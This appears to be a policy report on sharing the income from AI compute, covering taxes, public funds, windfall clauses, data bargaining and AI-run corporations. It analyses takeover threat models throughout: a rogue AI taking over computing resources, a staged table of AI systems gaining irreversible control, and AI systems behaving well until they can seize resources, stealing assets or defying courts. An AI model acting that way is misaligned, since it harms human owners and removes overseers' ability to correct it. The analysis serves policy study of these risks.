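The third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing resources or hunt it down. This would be more precise, but the tools are speculative and people might lose control of them too. Vermeer suggests the tools might have an advantage because they could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into. That advantage would be large if the rogue AI had only 1% of the world's compute, and would disappear if it had most of it.

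Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis, but above all prevent one. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be an essential part of any response. It is therefore a poor guide to stopping an AI system that controlled a few large, known campuses, which would be much easier to shut down. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, where a single government could reach it.

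Officials would first have to know who they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on it. If officials mistakenly blamed a foreign government, they might start a conflict with a country whose help they needed.

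### Would the old ways of reversing concentration still work?

Epidemics, wars, revolutions and the collapse of states have sometimes reduced inequality, but they also caused great suffering. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and wages then rose in much of western Europe because workers were scarce. In Restrepo's model, an epidemic after full automation would not raise wages, because employers would replace lost workers with compute.

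Losing chips could raise labour's share of output without making workers richer. In the earlier example, 100 accountants earn $100,000 each in an economy with 99,000 H100-equivalents, and their wages are 1% of output. If a disaster destroyed 90% of the chips, output would fall from $1 billion to $109 million and the labour share would rise to about 9%, but the accountants would still earn $100,000 each.

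The world wars reduced inequality partly because governments taxed the rich heavily to pay for them, and the need for millions of soldiers strengthened the case for such taxes. An automated army would remove that need and, if it were loyal, would not join a revolution. If a state collapsed, human owners could lose property that courts and police had protected. AI systems that relied on the state's power grid would lose their compute too, unless they could maintain a grid themselves.

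Some reversals have been much less violent. After the Second World War, governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan bought or took land from landlords and sold it cheaply to tenants. They could do this because they were stronger than the landlords, and because nobody could hide the land or move it abroad. A government could transfer a data centre in the same way if its police still obeyed it. But because chips lose value much faster than land, a family would need a share in a business that kept replacing the chips.

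Antitrust law does less to spread wealth. When American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in the new companies, so John D. Rockefeller remained extremely rich. Breaking up a company that controlled a large share of compute could make it harder for its executives to threaten a government, but could also leave its owners just as wealthy. A breakup would do little about delegated control if the same AI model then managed all the new companies.

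As long as people controlled the courts and could enforce their decisions, land reform and antitrust would still work against human owners and against AI systems that had taken over management without resisting the law. Once AI systems could defy a court, people would have to withhold what the systems needed or use force.

### From a reversible contract to an irreversible order

Control could become harder to reverse in roughly the following stages, though a sudden seizure of power could skip several of them. The last stage is a regime that might be stable for millions of years.

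| Stage | How people could still reverse it | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems manage an owner's compute under a contract | The owner cancels the contract | Managers reject some proposals and have recently run the site without the AI systems |
| 2. The owner has nobody left who can do the work | The owner trains new staff or changes supplier | Practice shutdowns fail, or the company stops holding them |
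| 3. Hospitals, payments and supply chains rely on the same systems | A government replaces them gradually or accepts the losses from a shutdown | Officials expect recovery to take months or years, and exempt the systems from shutdown orders |
| 4. AI systems direct compute for their own ends but depend on willing suppliers | Courts, power companies and chip makers stop cooperating | The systems ignore their owners' instructions, and their share of compute falls when sellers refuse them chips |
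| 5. People still do essential physical work but cannot safely refuse | Workers and governments in several countries act together | Chips and electricity keep reaching the systems despite an official ban |
| 6. AI systems can run mines, power stations and chip factories alone | People or rival AI systems with enough compute use force | These sites operate for long periods without people, and robots there repair one another |
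| 7. Self-sufficient AI systems also control every army and have no rivals | People have no known way to reverse it | No independent government or company holds enough weapons or compute to resist |

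## Which rules made in advance would change who gains?

A government can pass a rule on who will share the income from compute before that income becomes large, while people still run the courts and the tax office. Such a rule would be much harder to pass once a few owners or AI systems are rich enough to resist it.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They consider it essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme under full automation. Taxing what rich people spend would eventually raise similar amounts, but the rich could put off spending until a government lowered the rate, keeping their capital and the influence that comes with it in the meantime.

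The tax would discourage saving, which would do more damage than it does today because growth under full automation comes mainly from building more machines. Trammell and Patel would accept slower growth, but they suggest relying heavily on taxing inheritances to limit the harm. People care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they did not live to spend. A government could therefore tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for every child, without discouraging saving as much.

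Both taxes are suited to compute that people own. Owners who delegate control still owe the tax, although an AI system may prepare the return and look for loopholes. But an inheritance tax would raise nothing from an AI system that held compute itself and did not die.

Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an owner has the same amount of equipment in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the owner sends all new investment to the other, that country will have twice as much equipment as the first after about a decade at a return of 5% a year, or after a year at a return of 100%. Chips can move quickly even when returns are low. If they lose 30% of their value each year and the owner replaces them only in the low-tax country, that country will have twice as much chip value as the other in about 14 months.

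Governments can sometimes punish tax havens. In 2010, an American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel point out that such threats work because havens have small economies. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it. AI systems might help governments monitor one another and keep a common tax in place, but Trammell and Patel call this hope tenuous.

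### What a tax on compute would pay each person

If a government pays out all the revenue equally, the payment is:

payment per person = tax rate × compute's share of income × total income ÷ population

The table applies a 20% tax worldwide, with a population of 8 billion. The first row uses the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, each earning $16,500 a year, as in the earlier example of what investors require. The second row assumes that world output grows tenfold and that compute receives 70% of it. In the last column, the tax applies only to what remains after owners replace the 30% of value that chips lose each year.

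| | Total income from compute | Payment from a tax on all of it | Payment from a tax after replacement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by the end of 2025 | $330 billion | About $8 | About $0.75 |
| Output ten times as large, 70% of it from compute | $840 trillion | $21,000 | About $1,900 |

A tax on compute could fund almost nothing today. It could support everyone in the second row, but only if it also applied to the money that owners need to replace their chips.

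These amounts are based on the assumption that the tax does not change how much compute people build. Albrecht argues that it would, because savers want a certain return and spend their money instead of investing it if a tax pushes their return below that level. Compute then becomes scarcer, and its price rises until owners earn the same return after tax as they did before the tax. Even if the tax were worldwide, so that owners could not avoid it by moving their chips abroad, they could still build fewer.

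Taxing all of a chip's income would raise the price of computing much more than taxing only the savers' return. Without a tax, a chip has to earn 33% of its price each year, with 30% for replacement and 3% for savers. A 20% tax on all its income would raise that to 41.25%, making computing 25% more expensive. A 20% tax on only the savers' return would raise it to 33.75%, making computing about 2% more expensive. If businesses cut their use of compute by roughly 2% for every 1% increase in price, the tax on all income would shrink the stock by 36% and reduce the payment from $21,000 to $16,800.

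Albrecht's main point is that workers would bear the cost. When businesses have to pay more for capital, they can pay less for labour:

percentage fall in wages ≈ percentage rise in the cost of capital × (capital's share of income ÷ labour's share)

If compute were the only capital and its owners received 70% of income, even the 2% increase in its cost would lower wages by about 5%. Workers would lose about $19 trillion a year, at least as much as the tax brought in. Equal payments would still help people with low wages or no job, but mostly at the expense of better-paid workers, and the owners' return would stay the same.

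This is a serious objection while labour still earns a large part of income. It is weaker in Restrepo's model, where wages stop depending on the amount of compute once compute can do all essential work. A tax that slowed construction would then reduce growth but not wages, as long as owners kept enough chips running. Taxing capital heavily too early could therefore hurt the people the tax was meant to help. A rate that rose as labour's share of income fell would carry less risk.

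### Taxes when work earns little

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing different things at two stages. At the first stage, labour earns little but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

highest revenue ÷ output = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

ε measures how much people reduce their work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share of income is 60%, a tax on wages could raise up to 46% of output. At a share of 30%, the maximum is 26%, which would require a tax rate of 87%. That is close to the 25% of GDP that all American taxes raise now. At a share of 5%, a wage tax would raise less than 5% of output at any rate.

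Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumption. A rate of 37.5% on everything Americans consume would raise as much as all their present taxes. A family that earned and spent $1,000 could buy goods priced at about $727 before tax, roughly what it could buy after a 27% income tax. Unlike a tax on the return to capital, a constant consumption tax does not penalise people for saving, and it raises money from existing fortunes when their owners spend them. However, people can evade it, and it does not cover work they do for themselves at home, such as washing dishes by hand.

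Some proposals tax AI directly by charging for tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them. A hospital taxed on the tokens it used to schedule operations might choose a worse scheduling method. For similar reasons, they advise against relying on taxes on chips or robots at this stage. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by other researchers, concludes that taxing AI itself becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones.

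The effect of a token tax also depends on how the government spends the revenue. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the tax reduces income inequality in the short run if the government pays the money out equally. The reduction is smaller if the government subsidises labour instead, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI.

A consumption tax would raise little revenue if compute owners consumed almost nothing. This could happen if a few human owners already had everything they wanted to buy, or if, under delegated control, an AI manager kept reinvesting all the profits. It would also happen if AI systems held the compute and spent their income on goals of their own. In this situation, which is Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, they would tax the capital itself.

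Taxing capital is like harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of one model, the best tax rate depends only on how much people prefer income today to income next year, and a common estimate of that preference gives a rate of 4% of capital a year. If people are less willing than this version assumes to accept a low income now in return for a higher one later, and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%.

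Suppose AI systems start with $1,000 trillion of capital, which grows to $1,200 trillion in a year. At 4%, the tax pays each of 8 billion people $6,000, and payments then grow by about 15% a year. At 11%, it pays $16,500, but payments grow by only about 7% a year. After 14 years, the yearly payment is larger at the lower rate.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest building this tax on corporate income tax, because governments already collect that from non-human legal entities. Governments would have to remove the deductions for depreciation and interest, which exempt most of the ordinary return on capital. The model gives no weight to the welfare of AI systems, so the best rate could be lower if those systems were digital minds that needed the resources. It also assumes that AI systems pay the tax, although one powerful enough to refuse would choose its own rate.

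### Owning a share of the compute

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns broadly. But chips, unlike land, don't last, so a public owner would have to spend most of the income from its chips on replacing them.

Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital without central planning. AI entrepreneurs compete with one another, and people receive cash to spend as they choose. But the officials who controlled the payments would be very powerful, as they are in states that depend on oil revenue.

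Alaska and Norway have shared income from oil for decades. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between about $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to reduce a budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the constitution, which protects the fund's capital, did not guarantee the dividend.

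Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each inhabitant. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, around $10,000 per person, through the ordinary budget. The fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, including large technology firms, so Norwegians already own a small part of the AI industry.

Both governments could claim a large part of the oil income from early on, whereas companies already own most AI compute. An American fund as large as Norway's per person would need about $120 trillion, as much as the world produces in a year. A government could build such a fund by buying shares while they were still affordable, or by collecting a tax in shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal for such a tax by the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz. If a company with 100 million shares issued 5 million more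 to the public, the public would own 4.8% of it. The company would not need cash to pay the tax, and the public would gain if the company became enormously valuable.

Korinek and Lockwood see such funds as insurance. A small stake costs little if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and could pay for a great deal if AI takes over most work. They also mention universal basic capital, which means giving people shares of their own. A 2025 US law set up a small scheme of this kind, which puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. After 18 years, that would grow to about $2,400 at 5% a year, or about $27,000 at 20%.

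A personal account is harder for a government to cut than Alaska's dividend, but the account's owner can spend it all. Trammell and Patel think a limit on how quickly people may spend could become necessary, because someone who used up their capital after automation could not earn more by working. They also propose a minimum rate of spending for the rich, so that the most determined savers do not end up owning everything. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets each year, though that rate would hardly slow a fortune earning many times as much.

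Public funds and personal accounts can spread the income from compute when people hold it or have delegated its management. Neither would help if AI systems held the compute themselves and ignored their shareholders.

### Promises by AI companies

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Suppose a company promises half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, currently about $1.2 trillion. If it later made $2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, or $50 for every person in the world. Companies may agree more easily now because none earns nearly that much, so the promise costs them almost nothing today.

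A company that rich would also have the most to gain by breaking its promise, and might be able to influence the courts that enforced it. It could also stay below the threshold by splitting itself up. Even a company that kept its promise might never owe anything. In Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario, each leading AI company makes $100 billion in profit and world output is $672 trillion, so a company's profit would have to be 67 times larger to reach 1% of world output. The clause is useful if one company makes enormous profits, but not if most of the income goes to many owners of data centres.

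In April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would pay some of the proceeds of AI directly to citizens, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. The fund would hold shares in AI companies and other businesses, and AI companies would provide part of the initial money, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four day work week*, an online summary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

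In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio sees OpenAI's policy document as self-promotion by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI received more than 400 responses to its ideas, and in August *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects. The grants may improve the proposals, but they do not commit OpenAI to giving up any of its shares or income.

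### Bargaining over information

AI developers also need information from journalists, researchers, artists and users. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that these people should sell it together. Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of its value then goes to whoever has enough capital to exploit it.

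Suppose 100 local newspapers cover overlapping events, and an AI company gains $100 million a year from using all their articles. If one newspaper refuses to sell, the company can find most of the same facts in the others and loses only $100,000. Each newspaper bargaining alone can therefore get at most $100,000, which comes to $10 million for all 100. If they bargain together, the company could lose all $100 million, so they can ask for far more.

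Vincent and colleagues propose that trusted organisations hold the information and negotiate for everyone who produced it. Besides payment, these organisations could ask a developer to report how it used the information or to keep it out of certain products. They could also hold back some information to test whether a model was safe, since a test is less useful if the model was trained on the answers.

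The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which may treat producers who bargain together as an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such groups lawful and researchers to develop ways to measure how much each source contributes to a model. They acknowledge that a powerful enough group of sellers could harm the market too.

More fundamentally, developers may stop needing most of the data people can sell. They already have huge collections of old text, and they increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers. Data from new events, experiments and medical records would still be valuable, so the people who produce it would keep some bargaining power for longer. But people with no data to sell would receive nothing unless the organisations shared their income more widely.

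This kind of bargaining can work when humans hold the compute, or when they delegate control to AI managers that have to respect the owners' contracts. An AI system pursuing its own goals would pay for the information only if it could not copy it or collect it itself.

### Companies run by AI systems

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an invented case in which an AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant brings in agents built by several companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

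Arbel and colleagues propose algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could own compute, sign contracts and appear in court. Its human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, which the manager would use to act for the A-corp. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100, and anyone dealing with those agents could check their permissions in a public registry. Eventually, the law would require AI agents that act in public to belong to an A-corp, and would require businesses to check that they do.

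The proposal uses property to influence how AI systems behave. If an A-corp causes harm, a court can fine it, leaving its manager with less money and compute to pursue its own goals. The manager therefore has a reason to be careful even if it feels nothing and does not care about the law. It also has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's assets.

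The rule that directors must be human is one legal obstacle, and Idaho and Utah also have laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. An A-corp needs a smaller legal change than full AI personhood, because the company would be the legal person and a human would own it. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that make decisions by algorithm.

Salib and Goldstein have also argued for giving AI systems rights as a way to protect human safety and promote economic growth. The argument for A-corps relies on similar reasoning. An AI system with a legal way to acquire resources has less to gain from stealing them, and systems that profit from trade have a reason to help stop any system that threatens that trade.

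An AI system might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to take over. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp's assets would be visible and courts could confiscate them, whereas an AI system without legal options would acquire resources in secret. This argument is good as long as the courts are stronger than the A-corps and the registry catches systems that hide part of what they own.

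Another objection is that successful A-corps would grow into an oligarchy of AI systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the income from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps, perhaps with less harm than taxing people, since AI systems may not work less when they keep less of what they earn. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record.

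These replies assume that voters still control the government. A-corps would make delegated control easier to supervise, but they would not make ownership more equal, because their profits would belong to their human owners. If AI systems gained the right to own themselves and their compute, human owners would lose their claim to those profits.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp's owner might pay its AI manager a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for the manager's own goals. Developers could make similar agreements with AI systems that hold no company position, for example by offering them compute in return for revealing their real goals or reporting other systems that break the rules.

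Suppose an AI manager could try to steal assets worth $100 million to it, and would end up with nothing if it failed. A salary worth $20 million makes honesty the better choice if theft has less than a 20% chance of success. If the system becomes able to succeed half the time, the salary has to be worth $50 million. Agreements therefore become more expensive as AI systems become more capable or law enforcement weakens.

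The AI system also needs a reason to believe it will be paid. An owner could take all the company's assets as dividends and close it down, and a developer could delete a model after it had done its part. Contract rights would let the system, or a trustee acting for it, sue the owner. Both sides would have to agree on who was entitled to the payment, since paying one copy gives no incentive to another copy with different goals.

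A bad agreement could leave people worse off, because an AI system might save its salary for a later attempt to take control. Small payments that it could spend only on harmless projects would be safer. Payment also cannot secure the cooperation of a system whose goal requires everything people own, unless the system thinks it would probably lose a fight.

### What each rule needs from a state

Nearly all these rules rely on a government that can make somebody obey, although they require different things of it.

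| Rule | Whose control of compute it suits | What a government must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital or consumption | Human owners, including those who delegate | Find the owner or buyer, and seize property when someone does not pay |
| A yearly tax on capital held by AI systems | AI systems that hold compute themselves | Measure their assets and take part of them despite resistance |
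| Public funds and personal accounts | Human owners, including those who delegate | Make companies pay dividends and respect shareholders' votes |
| A windfall clause | A company whose managers or AI systems control the profits | Hold the company to its promise after it has become extremely rich |
| Collective bargaining over information | Human owners, including those who delegate | Stop developers from taking information without permission |
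| A-corps | Human owners who delegate | Keep unregistered AI systems out of banks and markets, and confiscate assets |
| Payments for cooperation | AI systems that direct compute or could seize it | Enforce both sides' promises, unless each side can punish the other |

A public stake in a data centre is worth nothing if the AI systems running it ignore the shareholders and no court can stop them. Setting up a public fund early to hold the stake would not change this, because somebody would still have to enforce the shareholders' rights.

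Agreements with AI systems could last longer than the other rules. While people supply the electricity and chips, they can cut them off if the AI systems break a promise, and the systems can refuse to work if people break one, so neither side needs a court. Once AI systems could manage without people, the agreement would hold only if the systems wanted to keep it or expected other AI systems to enforce it.
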